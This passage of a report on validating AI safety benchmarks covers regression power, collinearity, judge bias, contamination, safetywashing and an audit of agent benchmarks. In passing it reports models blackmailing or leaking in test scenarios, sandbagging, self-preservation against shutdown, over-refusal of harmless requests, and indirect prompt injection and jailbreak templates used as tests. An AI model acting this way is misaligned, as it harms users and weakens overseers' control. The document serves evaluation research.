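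Early evidence suggested the opposite. *The Informational Content of Implied Volatility* (Canina and Figlewski, 1993) studied options on the S&P 100, an index of large American companies. It found that implied volatility had virtually no correlation with later volatility and did not incorporate information contained in recent volatility. *The relation between implied and realized volatility* (Christensen and Prabhala, 1998) found that, in the same market, implied volatility predicted later volatility better than past volatility did. In some of its regressions, past volatility added nothing.

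Christensen and Prabhala attribute the difference to their longer data series and non-overlapping forecast periods. If an analyst makes a one-month forecast every day, each outcome covers almost the same days as the one before, so hundreds of observations may contain only a few dozen separate months. They also found that the relation between implied and later volatility shifted around the stock market crash of October 1987, which explains why implied volatility looked more biased in earlier work.

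Measurement error was another possible explanation. Corrado and Miller (2005), in *The Forecast Quality of CBOE Implied Volatility Indexes*, show that error in measuring implied volatility pushes its weight in the regression below one and the weight of past volatility above zero, even if past volatility adds no information. Christensen and Prabhala proposed replacing each month's implied volatility with the value predicted from the previous month's, whose random error should be unrelated to the current month's. Economists call the earlier value an instrument. When Corrado and Miller used several instruments of this kind on data from 1988 to 1994, the slope relating later volatility to implied volatility rose from 0.64 to 0.86, closer to the slope of one expected from an unbiased forecast.

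The remedy doesn't always help. For 1995 to 2003, the uncorrected slope was already 0.89, and the instruments raised it to 1.28. *Semiparametric Analysis of Stationary Fractional Cointegration and the Implied-Realized Volatility Relation* (Christensen and Nielsen, 2001) uses a different method, based only on the slow movements in both series, where short-lived errors matter less. On weekly data for the broader S&P 500 index, this method raised the slope from 0.38 to 0.89.

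An analyst can create an instrument by randomly splitting a test's tasks into two halves. They use the scores on one half to predict the scores on the other, then use the predicted scores in the regression. This removes error specific to the tasks in one half, but not error that both halves share, such as error from a faulty scaffold.

Besides noise and overlapping data, missing variables may also distort the regression. Bandi and Perron (2001), in *Long memory and the relation between implied and realized volatility*, give the example of the changing premium that traders may demand for bearing risk. For AI models, one missing variable is the safeguards a developer adds after a bad test score, which may reduce misuse without changing the score.

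In currency markets the evidence is more mixed. Neely (2002), in *Forecasting Foreign Exchange Volatility*, tested the main explanations for the bias in implied volatility on options for four currencies against the dollar, and none accounted for it. Statistical forecasts added information to implied volatility but didn't significantly improve traders' hedging. Christensen and Busch later found that implied volatility adds information to past volatility in currency, stock and bond markets. The two findings are compatible, because a forecast can add information to others without containing all the information in them.

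### How many models the regression needs

A panel may be too small to detect an informative evaluation. For a partial correlation of ρ with k control variables, the number of independent models needed is approximately

n = ((z₁ + z₂) / arctanh ρ)² + 3 + k

where arctanh ρ is ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)). For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists, z₂ is 0.84. With one control and a partial correlation of 0.3, arctanh ρ is 0.31, and the formula gives 86 models. For a partial correlation of 0.5 it gives about 30.

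The formula assumes the control contains no random error. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated latent-variable analyses in which the control did contain error and overlapped heavily with the new measure. The last two columns of the table show their results.

| True partial correlation | Models needed, exact control (formula) | Control with reliability 0.8 | Control with reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
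| 0.5 | 30 | – | – |
| 0.3 | 86 | 180 | 1,200 |
| 0.2 | 195 | 400 | 2,300 |
| 0.1 | 784 | 1,600 | tens of thousands |

Measurement error mattered much less when the overlap was small. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 then took only about 110 cases, even with a reliability of 0.4. The easiest way to increase power may therefore be to measure the baseline more reliably by running more capability benchmarks on the models already in the panel.

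By the same formula, detecting the gain from Test B (partial correlation 0.375) would take about 55 models. Detecting the gain from Test A would take about 4,500, far more than any panel could include, but that gain is too small to matter.

In a small panel, a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that an evaluation adds nothing, so the analyst should report an interval rather than draw that conclusion. With 20 models and one control, an evaluation with a true partial correlation of 0.3 has only about a 24% chance of reaching significance. The study of the AgentHarm safety score mentioned earlier had 19 models. If those models were independent, the 95% interval around its partial correlation of −0.23 would run from about −0.63 to 0.27, and the one around 0.72 from about 0.38 to 0.89.

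Significant estimates from small panels also tend to be too large. With 20 models and one control, an estimated partial correlation is significant only if its absolute value is above about 0.46. If the true value is 0.2, every significant positive estimate is more than twice the true value.

### Related models and overlapping predictors

These calculations require independent models, and models from the same developer are rarely independent. If each developer contributes m models, a panel of n models is worth roughly

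n / (1 + (m − 1) r_s r_e)

independent ones. Here r_s is the correlation between the new scores of two models from the same developer, and r_e is the correlation between their forecast errors, both after removing what the baseline explains. Take 40 models, five from each of eight developers, with both correlations at 0.7. The panel is then worth about 14 independent models. The smallest partial correlation it can detect with 80% power rises from 0.44 to about 0.72.

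The regression can also show a link between scores and outcomes only because some models are related. Suppose one company trains its models to refuse a wide range of requests and also bans abusive users quickly. All its models will score well on a refusal test and have low misuse rates, even if the bans account for all of the low misuse. An analyst can check for this by subtracting each developer's average from both the scores and the outcomes, then testing whether models that score better than others from the same developer also cause less harm. This comparison discards all differences between developers, including informative ones, so it needs several models from each.

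Comparing models only within developers leaves little data. With five developers and two models each, there are only 32 ways to shuffle errors within developers, so no p-value can be below about 0.03. Resampling whole developers is also unreliable when there are only five. Grouping models by company may not be right either, because some companies build on another company's open model or train on its outputs. The analyst should group models by ancestry where it is known.

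Baseline signals correlate with new scores as well as with each other. Strong correlation between predictors, called collinearity, makes their separate weights hard to estimate. Suppose a capability index explains 36% of the variance in misuse, and a rise of one standard deviation in a new score raises misuse by 0.3 standard deviations when the index is held constant. If the score doesn't correlate with the index, it adds 9 percentage points to the variance explained, as Test B did. If it correlates at 0.9, it adds only 0.3² × (1 − 0.9²), or 1.7 points, and detecting the gain takes about 290 models instead of 55.

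Dropping the index from the regression would make the new score's weight more precise, but that weight would then include what the index already predicts. Dropping release date would cause the same problem, because it tends to track both capability and safety training. It is better to add models for which these variables don't rise and fall together, such as equally capable models with different safety training.

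### Ceilings and narrow ranges

A test that correlates with misuse across all models may say little about the leading ones. If the correlation is r in the full panel, and a subset's scores have a standard deviation u times as large, the correlation in the subset is

r u / √(1 − r² + r² u²)

assuming that the same straight line and the same scatter apply throughout. A correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.28 when the spread of scores halves, so the variance explained falls from 25% to under 8%. The formula also works in reverse, to estimate the full-range correlation from a narrow sample. But a developer choosing tests for its next leading model needs the correlation among leading models, even if it is lower.

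The effect of a ceiling depends on which test has it. If models score near the maximum on the new evaluation, the information it might have added is lost. For example, if two models have true success rates of 97% and 99%, the standard error of the difference between their scores on a 200-task test is about 1.4 points, so the test may rank them in the wrong order.

If the *baseline* test has a ceiling, a new test can look more original than it is. For example, six models might all score between 98% and 100% on an old hacking test but differ considerably in hacking skill. A harder new test would separate them and improve forecasts of misuse, but adding harder tasks to the old test might have given the developer the same information. A fair comparison would therefore use as its baseline a capability index, or an updated version of the old test, that still separates the strongest models.

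### Trying many analyses

An analyst with three plausible baselines, four outcomes and two ways of scoring refusals has 24 possible regressions. If these were independent and the new evaluation added no information, there would be a 71% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level. Regressions on the same models are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but it may still be far above 5%. The analyst can also choose which models to include, and removing one odd model from a panel of 20 can change the result. At least one correlation reported for a safety benchmark has disappeared in a larger panel.

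The most direct protection is to publish the baseline, outcome, model list and equation before looking at the results. If the search has already happened, the shuffling test can account for it. The analyst runs all 24 regressions on each shuffled dataset and records the best result, then compares the best real result with the distribution of these recorded results. Within each shuffled dataset, all the regressions have to use the same shuffle of the models to preserve the overlap between the regressions.

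The analyst can also check the result by settling on an equation and then testing it, unchanged, on models released later. A result that came from trying many specifications should shrink or disappear.

### Shared judges and published tests

Many safety tests use an AI model as a judge to decide whether an answer is harmful. If the same judge also grades the outcome, its biases affect both measurements. This distorts the regression when the biases favour some models over others, for example when the judge is lenient towards answers with polite warnings. A judge that is equally strict with every model has little effect on the regression, because it shifts all the scores together.

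Suppose such a preference accounts for 30% of the variance in both the test score and the graded outcome, and the models' actual behaviour in the two settings is unrelated. The two measurements will still correlate at 0.3. Controlling for a capability index won't remove this correlation if the preference is unrelated to capability. If the index correlates at 0.6 with the graded outcome, the test will have a partial correlation of 0.375 and a gain of 9 points. Test B had the same figures, so an analyst who saw only the regression could not tell whether the test was a useful measure of deception or only reflected the shared judge's preference.

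An outcome that needs no judgement, such as whether an attack program runs, avoids the bias that arises when one judge grades both the test and the outcome. Otherwise, a different judge should grade the outcome without seeing the model's name or test score. Two AI judges from the same developer may have similar preferences, so people should grade at least a sample of the outcomes. Researchers can also measure the bias by having two judges each grade both the test and the outcome. If the correlation is 0.45 when the same judge grades both and 0.20 when different judges do, more than half of the 0.45 probably comes from sharing a judge.

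Publication can weaken a test that was informative when researchers validated it. Developers may deliberately train on its tasks, or the tasks may enter training data through copies on the web. Scores then rise without a matching change in behaviour, and by different amounts for different models. If these increases double the variance of the scores and are unrelated to misuse, the test explains half as much of the variance in misuse as before, so a correlation of 0.5 between scores and misuse falls to 0.35.

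Models trained after a test is published may have trained on its tasks, so their scores may no longer predict misuse. A regression on older models can't detect this. The analyst should estimate the test's weight separately for models trained before and after publication, or give newer models both the published tasks and a private set of the same kind. A model that does much better on the published tasks has probably trained on them. If scores on the private set still predict misuse, the test design is sound and only the published tasks need replacing.

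## How much of a safety score general capability and compute explain

Before collecting any data on outcomes, a developer with a capability index can correlate a new safety test's scores with the index across a set of models. If the correlation is near 1 or −1, the index nearly determines the score, and the developer usually learns little from running the test. A correlation near 0 doesn't show whether the test is worth running, since noise also produces low correlations.

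### Safetywashing

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied this check to more than 20 safety benchmarks for language models. Safetywashing is their name for presenting a capability gain as a safety gain. If a benchmark mostly tracks capability, a developer can raise its score by training a larger model and advertise the result as safety progress.

They first built a capability index from 12 benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then gave each model i the score

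cᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

where zᵢⱼ is the model's rescaled score on benchmark j. Principal component analysis chooses the weights that spread the models out as much as possible, subject to the squared weights summing to 1. The index captured 70.8% of the variance in the 12 benchmarks across 26 chat models. Across 27 base models, which lack the further training that produces a chatbot, it captured 78.3%.

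Where developers had not published training compute, Ren and colleagues estimated it as six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text) in the training data. They had compute figures for 21 of the 26 chat models. The table gives some of their rank correlations for chat models. Higher scores always mean safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means more capable models tended to score worse.

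| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 | −0.15 |
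| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 | −0.91 |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they tested were closely tied to capability. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. By that standard, ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench are hard to tell apart from capability benchmarks. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 0.82.

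A benchmark's topic was a poor guide to how strongly its scores correlated with capability. Like jailbreak tests, AdvGLUE is meant to test robustness to attack. It adds typos and misleading phrases to ordinary language questions, but these changes did not lower the correlation with capability, which was 0.66 for AdvGLUE and 0.62 for the unaltered questions.

The choice of metric also affected how closely calibration scores tracked accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Ren and colleagues found that chat models' Brier scores correlated at 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at 0.20. The Brier score adds the squared calibration error to a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, and that term accounted for most of the differences in Brier score between models.

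For forecasting, a strong negative correlation with general capability makes a safety test as redundant as a strong positive one. Ren and colleagues conclude that tests of hazardous knowledge such as WMDP are not prone to safetywashing, because more capable models score worse on them, but this conclusion is about incentives. The index accounts for about 77% of the variance in how the biosecurity questions rank the models. If another 10% is random error, only about 13% remains for anything specific to biosecurity.

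A developer may still need to run the test, because predicting a score from the index is too imprecise for a model close to a danger threshold. With a correlation of that size, the typical prediction error is still √(1 − 0.77), or 48%, of what it would be without the index.

Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. Their MACHIAVELLI scores, for example, barely distinguished the models.

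### When safety really does improve with capability

A benchmark may track capability because more capable models really are safer in the respect it measures. For example, a model that knows more should repeat fewer misconceptions. Ren and colleagues accept this, and argue that safety researchers should then work on other problems, since scaling will probably improve that property anyway. They add that overall risk may still rise, because hazardous knowledge also increases with capability. Even a benchmark that validly measures a safety improvement is redundant for a developer choosing tests if the index predicts its scores.

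*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) is a blog post summarising the paper's argument, and a reader raised a different objection there. More capable models tend to be newer, and newer models have usually had more safety work. The correlations may therefore reflect the history of AI development more than the properties of the benchmarks. If developers began removing hazardous knowledge from their strongest models, the negative correlation for WMDP could turn positive. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation with capability by including more safety-trained models.

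In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations don't show a causal or intrinsic link, and that they depend on the models and capability benchmarks chosen. He or she sees them as a starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models scale. adamk added that the method makes most sense when all the models come from the same class, meaning that their developers used a similar mix of training techniques.

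A redundant test could become informative when training methods change. Suppose two models have the same capability score, but the developer of one has removed its knowledge of dangerous pathogens. The capability score would predict the same WMDP result for both models, and only running WMDP would reveal the difference. A correlation calculated on models without this treatment would wrongly suggest that the test was unnecessary. Developers should therefore recalculate these correlations on recent models whenever training methods change.

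### A general alignment factor

The models in *Safetywashing* are now old, but larger and newer sets of models show a similar pattern for some kinds of safety test. Desai and colleagues found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. Their main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

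They also asked whether one underlying ability could predict a model's answers on two benchmarks as well as two separate abilities could. They measured accuracy by how often the prediction ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong. When they paired ethics benchmarks with capability benchmarks, using two abilities instead of one raised this figure by only 0.012, the same as for pairs of capability benchmarks. The increase was 0.062 when they paired refusal benchmarks with over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether models refuse harmless requests. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

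Some of the apparent link with capability may come from question format. In the study by Desai and colleagues, a multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with open-ended refusal tests. Among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, whether two benchmarks shared a format predicted their correlation better than whether they shared a concept. A multiple-choice safety test may therefore look redundant with a multiple-choice capability index even if an open-ended version would not.

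*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested the behaviour of 24 models from nine developers in 904 scenarios, many of them multi-turn conversations. The scenarios covered 37 behaviours, including honesty, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of human control. In one, a user with a flawed business plan claims expertise to get the model to withdraw its criticism. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the models on a scale from 1 to 5. In a check on 50 scenarios, its scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human rating.

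Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on others. About 95% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, with an average of 0.54. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variance, and the second explained 7.8%. Petrova and Burden call the first component a general alignment factor, by analogy with general intelligence in psychology. They confirmed the number of factors with parallel analysis, which keeps a component only if it explains more variance than a component from random data of the same size usually would. Only the general factor passed. But with 24 models and 37 behaviours, chance can produce a component that explains 14% of the variance, so the method could easily miss a real second factor.

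The general factor had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index across the 19 models that had both scores, so capability explained about 52% of the factor's variance. If the 19 models were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about 0.39 to 0.88, which corresponds to 16% to 78% of the variance. Capability clearly explains some of the variance, but the data are too imprecise to establish whether that share is minor or major.

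The developer, another baseline signal, may explain some of the rest. Anthropic and OpenAI models took the top five places, and Mistral models took the bottom three. Petrova and Burden suggest that the general factor could be an artefact of developers applying similar training to many behaviours at once. A buyer who knew a model's developer and capability score might therefore predict much of its alignment score without running the 904 scenarios. Using one judge to score every behaviour could also have strengthened the general factor.

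The behaviours that didn't follow the general factor may not be new dimensions of safety. Sandbagging, or deliberately hiding ability, correlated with the factor at only 0.23, but nearly all models scored close to the maximum on it. Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative correlation, at −0.11. Petrova and Burden see a possible tension between pursuing goals persistently and accepting shutdown. But with 24 models, the interval for that correlation runs from about −0.49 to 0.30, so the evidence for the tension is weak.

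Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found more than one dimension in a larger panel of eight safety benchmarks and 134 models. They used the models' answers to estimate each model's ability, each prompt's difficulty and how sharply each prompt separates models. A single factor explained 47% of the variance in the estimated abilities and fitted the data poorly. Three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% and fitted well. The correlation between refusal strictness and truthfulness was 0.01.

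The two studies may differ because they counted different things as a good answer. Petrova and Burden's judge gave top marks to answers that were both appropriate and helpful, so a model that refused everything would lose marks. Most of the benchmarks in the other study reward refusal, but OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Scores on OR-Bench-Hard correlated at about −0.7 with scores on two of the refusal benchmarks. In an average over all eight benchmarks, a model's gains from refusing more would be partly offset by its losses on OR-Bench-Hard, but indiscriminate refusal would still be rewarded because more of the benchmarks favour refusing.

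Safety tests can also be redundant with each other. Among the eight benchmarks, two of the refusal tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlated at 0.89. Three short tests of 25 prompts each, less than 2% of the full set, reproduced models' rankings on the three factors with correlations from 0.83 to 0.94. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend checking whether a new benchmark measures anything the existing set does not.

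### Scores reported as unrelated to capability

Scores on some recent safety benchmarks seem to have little connection to capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily AI agents take unsafe actions in areas such as cybersecurity. Its safety score correlated at only 0.10 with models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet both had high ratings, but Gemini was among the models most prone to unsafe actions and Claude was much less so.

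However, LMArena is a questionable measure of capability. *Safetywashing* treated an earlier version of it as an alignment benchmark and found a correlation of 0.62 between that version and the paper's own capability index. LMArena ratings are based on which answers people like, so they may miss some of the skills that affect unsafe actions, and a broader index might predict the safety score better.

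*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise appears to believe. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). Compute therefore accounts for 36% of the variance in the honesty ranking, although Petrova and Burden cite the benchmark as evidence that honesty doesn't correlate with general capability. The result does show that larger models are not automatically more honest, but knowing a model's compute still helps predict its honesty.

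Reported correlations also change with the set of models tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the correlation between capability and misalignment was −0.45 on 21 models and −0.16 on 40.

### Adjusting for model size

Two tests may correlate only because larger models do better on both. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted for model size using 4,395 open models and 19 reasoning tasks. For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve relating scores to the number of parameters, then subtracted the curve's prediction from each model's score. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so model size explained some of the overlap, but much of it remained.

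Without an adjustment for size, a single factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Kearns also fitted a model in which size influences the underlying abilities, using scores transformed to allow for the S-shaped relation. The largest factor's share in that model was 41%, but the transformation without the adjustment for size gave the same share. Analysts of safety scores could mistake the effect of a transformation for the effect of controlling for size, since many of these scores are percentages that bunch near 0 or 100.

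Kearns also tested his method's predictions by hiding one task at a time, estimating each model's abilities from the other 18, and using those estimates to predict the hidden scores. On the highest-scoring fifth of models, which he had kept out of the fit, the average squared error was 1.16 for his method, 1.47 for a rival method based on principal components, and 3.56 for model size alone. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), so the study doesn't establish that his predicts better. The results do suggest that other test scores predict a hidden score much better than model size does.

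### Adjusting for release date

Developers of leading commercial models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, adjusted for release date instead. Zhu took scores on 12 benchmarks from a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis. None of the benchmarks is a safety test, and four measure economically useful work, such as professional tasks and banking workflows. The main analysis used the 96 model configurations (each a model with a particular reasoning setting) that had scores on all 12.

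Zhu's procedure has two parts, and a group proposing a new safety test could use both. The structural test asks whether a set of benchmarks forms a factor of its own. Factor analysis treats each rescaled score zⱼ as a sum of a few hidden factors and a remainder specific to that benchmark:

zⱼ = λⱼ₁f₁ + λⱼ₂f₂ + λⱼ₃f₃ + εⱼ

The loadings, λ, give the weight of each factor in each benchmark. Zhu measured how far one factor dominates by dividing the sum of its squared loadings by the sum for all three factors. The result was 7.79/10.45, so this factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance. Release date explained about half of the variation in models' scores on this factor (R² = 0.505).

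The adjustment starts with a regression of each benchmark on release date, d:

zⱼ = β₀ⱼ + β₁ⱼd + rⱼ

Zhu then repeated the factor analysis on the remainders, rⱼ. If the general factor were only a shared trend over time, its share would fall sharply. It fell by 14.9 percentage points, to 59.6%. This was just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set before the analysis, so Zhu reported the prediction as failed. The 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are consistent with either a large effect of date or none.

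The verdict also depended on whether Zhu used one row per model or one per configuration. With one row per model, which the original analysis plan had named as the main unit, the drop was 24.1 points, well past the threshold.

The structural test required the economic benchmarks to form a separate factor after the adjustment for date. They failed because parallel analysis kept only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded at least 0.50 on the same one. But that factor was not specifically economic, because a test of broad knowledge loaded 0.69 on it and a set of hard coding tasks loaded 0.82.

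Later models really are better, so adjusting for release date also removes some relevant variation. Zhu's adjustment shows how much information the scores add to what a reader could guess from the release date. That suits a developer comparing a new test with information that is already available, but it could hide a real improvement in safety training that happened steadily over the same period.

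### Predicting one benchmark from the rest

The predictive test hides one benchmark and measures how well the other 11 predict it. Zhu divided the 96 configurations into five groups, fitted the predictions on four and tested them on the fifth, rotating until each group had served as the test group. One forecast used the average of the 11 benchmarks, and the other used three factors estimated from them. Zhu re-estimated the factors each time from the four fitting groups alone, so that nothing from the test group could leak into the forecast.

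With ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks weights to limit overfitting, the single index explained 77.1% of the variance in the economic scores and the three factors explained 80.8%. The factors' squared error was 0.037 lower than the index's (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where always predicting the average gives an error of about 1. This reduction is about 16% of the index's error. Counting each model only once gave almost the same reduction, 0.038.

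The benchmarks therefore failed the structural test but passed the predictive one. Zhu explains that a factor has to explain a lot of shared variance to stand out from random data on 96 configurations, whereas a small improvement in prediction can be statistically clear if it is consistent.

However, the gain reversed with decision-tree methods, which sort models into groups and predict each group's average. The three factors increased the squared error by 0.23 with random forests and by 0.18 with gradient boosting. Zhu notes that the tree methods predicted worse even from the single index, and got worse still with three inputs and so few models. Trees may also be less able to reconstruct an overall average from three separate factors, which a linear regression does easily. Still, the reversal is several times larger than the original gain, and the analysis plan had not specified which method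 to use. The evidence for extra structure therefore depends on assuming that scores combine linearly.

The three factors also improved predictions of the eight non-economic benchmarks, by 0.048 on average, so the whole set contains structure that one index misses. The result does not show that an economic benchmark adds information, because when Zhu hid one of them, the other three stayed among the predictors. Zhu says that showing added information would require hiding all four together or using an outside outcome.

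A good safety test can fail Zhu's predictive check because it measures something new. If a group designed the first good test of whether models sabotage research, no existing benchmark would measure anything similar, so neither the single index nor the factors would predict its scores. A test that produced random numbers would fail in the same way. Zhu acknowledges that the check assumes related benchmarks already exist, and that a test of something new has to be compared with an outside outcome. Passing shows that a test shares something with existing tests beyond general capability. That is a reason to collect outcome data, but it doesn't establish that the new test improves forecasts.

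### Compute as a legal signal

Regulators rely on training compute because developers can estimate it before training a model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Both laws use compute to identify which models need closer examination, and evaluations to measure what those models can do.

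The EU law requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. A developer whose model is above the compute threshold can argue that it doesn't pose systemic risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, using evidence that includes benchmark results. In both cases, evaluations are supposed to correct a classification based on compute, which they can do only if they contain information that compute lacks. California requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to summarise the results when they release a new frontier model. Neither law requires a developer to show that its evaluations predict harm better than compute or a capability index.

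Ren and colleagues found that compute and capability were almost interchangeable in older base models, with a rank correlation of 0.97. In Zhu's data, compute now seems to add little information beyond release date. For the 58 configurations with known compute, adjusting for date lowered the general factor's share by 16.5 points, while adjusting for both lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu thinks the likely reason is that later models are also larger, so date and compute overlap.

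A legal threshold also changes how much an evaluation can add, because the models above it differ less in compute than models in general. In *Safetywashing*, compute accounted for 83% of the variance in the biosecurity ranking. If the models above a threshold had only a quarter of that panel's spread in compute, and the relation were otherwise the same, compute would account for about 23% of the variance, by the earlier formula for narrow ranges. A regulator could then learn a good deal about the models the law covers from a biosecurity test that looked redundant across all models.

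## Safety benchmarks tested against other measured behaviour

The part of a safety score that capability, compute and release date don't explain could be useful information or noise. To tell which, researchers have to measure some other behaviour in the same models and check whether the unexplained part predicts it. Few have done so, and the most thorough attempt is probably *Safety, or Just Capability?*, a July 2026 audit by Youting Wang and four co-authors. It tests what safety benchmarks predict among models with similar general knowledge.

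### How the audit worked

Wang and colleagues ran four benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. In R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of agents' actions and judges whether the actions in each were safe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent follows an attacker's instruction hidden in the data that a tool returns, an attack called indirect prompt injection. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out 44 harmful multi-step tasks. Its safety score is one minus the average share of a task's grading criteria that the agent meets. AgentDojo also tests prompt injection, but only five models completed it, too few to analyse.

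The panel had up to 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024 or 2025, and 18 of them had valid scores on the first three benchmarks. To control for capability, Wang and colleagues averaged each model's standardised scores on two knowledge tests: 500 questions from MMLU, which covers dozens of school and professional subjects, and the 198 very hard science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Neither test measures planning or tool use, so this control is narrower than the Epoch Capabilities Index. A safety score that adds information beyond this control might not add any beyond a broader index.

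The study compared the benchmarks with three outcomes. For task success, each model served simulated customers in 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and software checked the results. For misalignment, each model made 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak information. For jailbreak safety, each model received 50 forbidden requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, wrapped in three published templates for getting round safeguards.

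For each pair of safety score and outcome, Wang and colleagues calculated the partial correlation, controlling for knowledge. They used the models' ranks instead of their raw scores so that one extreme model wouldn't dominate the result. A positive value means that models ranking safer on the benchmark than their knowledge predicts also tend to rank better on the outcome than it predicts. The researchers computed the intervals by resampling developers, keeping each developer's models together.

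| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaking | Jailbreak safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tests alone | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge, given knowledge | −0.09 (−0.62 to 0.41) | 0.37 (−0.16 to 0.74) | −0.11 (−0.73 to 0.56) |
| InjecAgent, given knowledge | 0.16 (−0.28 to 0.62) | 0.28 (−0.30 to 0.57) | 0.21 (−0.36 to 0.67) |
| AgentHarm, given knowledge | −0.23 (−0.79 to 0.23) | 0.13 (−0.39 to 0.59) | 0.72 (0.17 to 0.97) |

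The R-Judge row uses specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly calls harmless.

### Eight links that the audit could not detect

Wang and colleagues checked whether safety scores predicted success at customer service tasks, which a test of harmful behaviour has no obvious reason to predict. A safety score that did so among equally knowledgeable models might be measuring some practical skill that the knowledge tests miss. They detected no such link, but this is weak evidence that none exists. With 18 models, the audit needed a partial correlation of about 0.62 to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and a correlation that strong would explain 38% of the variance that knowledge leaves unexplained. If the true partial correlation were 0.4, the chance of detecting it would be only about 35%, so the audit could easily miss a useful test. AgentHarm's interval for task success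 extends to −0.79, so the data can't rule out that models with good AgentHarm scores are much worse at ordinary work.

Blackmail and leaking are closer to what an alignment evaluation should predict. Mistral-Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions, while o3-mini did so in 1%. All three safety scores had positive partial correlations with avoiding this behaviour, but none was statistically significant.

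R-Judge's correlation with this outcome also depended on the scoring rule and the set of models tested. Scoring by balanced accuracy, which averages a model's performance on harmless and unsafe records, lowered the correlation from 0.37 to 0.04. Across the 18 shared models, the outcome correlated at 0.41 with specificity, the share of harmless records a model correctly identifies, but at −0.46 with the share of unsafe records it catches. When Wang and colleagues extended the specificity analysis to 25 models, the correlation fell to 0.23. The outcome is also noisy, because models' blackmail and leaking rates correlated at only 0.54.

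### Two tests of the same behaviour

The one clear result is AgentHarm's partial correlation of 0.72 with jailbreak safety, controlling for knowledge. AgentHarm explains about 52% of the remaining variance in the jailbreak ranking. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the unexplained part of that ranking among models, a correlation this large appeared only about five times in 10,000.

AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, AgentHarm by giving it tools and the jailbreak test by using jailbreak templates in chat. Their agreement is therefore partly convergent evidence, meaning agreement between two tests of the same thing. It shows that AgentHarm scores aren't just noise and that they carry over to a different setting, but not that they predict real misuse. The audit's baseline contained only knowledge tests, so a developer who already had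 the jailbreak results might learn nothing new from AgentHarm.

A study of chat benchmarks suggests that two tests of harmful compliance can agree strongly for reasons unrelated to any specific danger. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared how harm benchmarks rank 13 open models. For fraud, rankings from different benchmarks correlated at 0.84 on average. But within a single benchmark, the fraud ranking correlated at 0.81 with rankings for other kinds of harm, so most of the agreement probably came from a general tendency to comply. Three of the models had been modified to remove refusals, which would raise all these correlations. For privacy, different benchmarks correlated at only 0.29, even though they used the same label.

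Wang and colleagues tested several other explanations for the partial correlation of 0.72. OpenAI models graded both AgentHarm and the jailbreak answers, which could inflate the correlation. But when they replaced the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate graded by Google's Gemini, the partial correlation only fell to 0.67. They also found almost no link between AgentHarm scores and refusing harmless requests, which counts against the idea that the safest models refuse everything.

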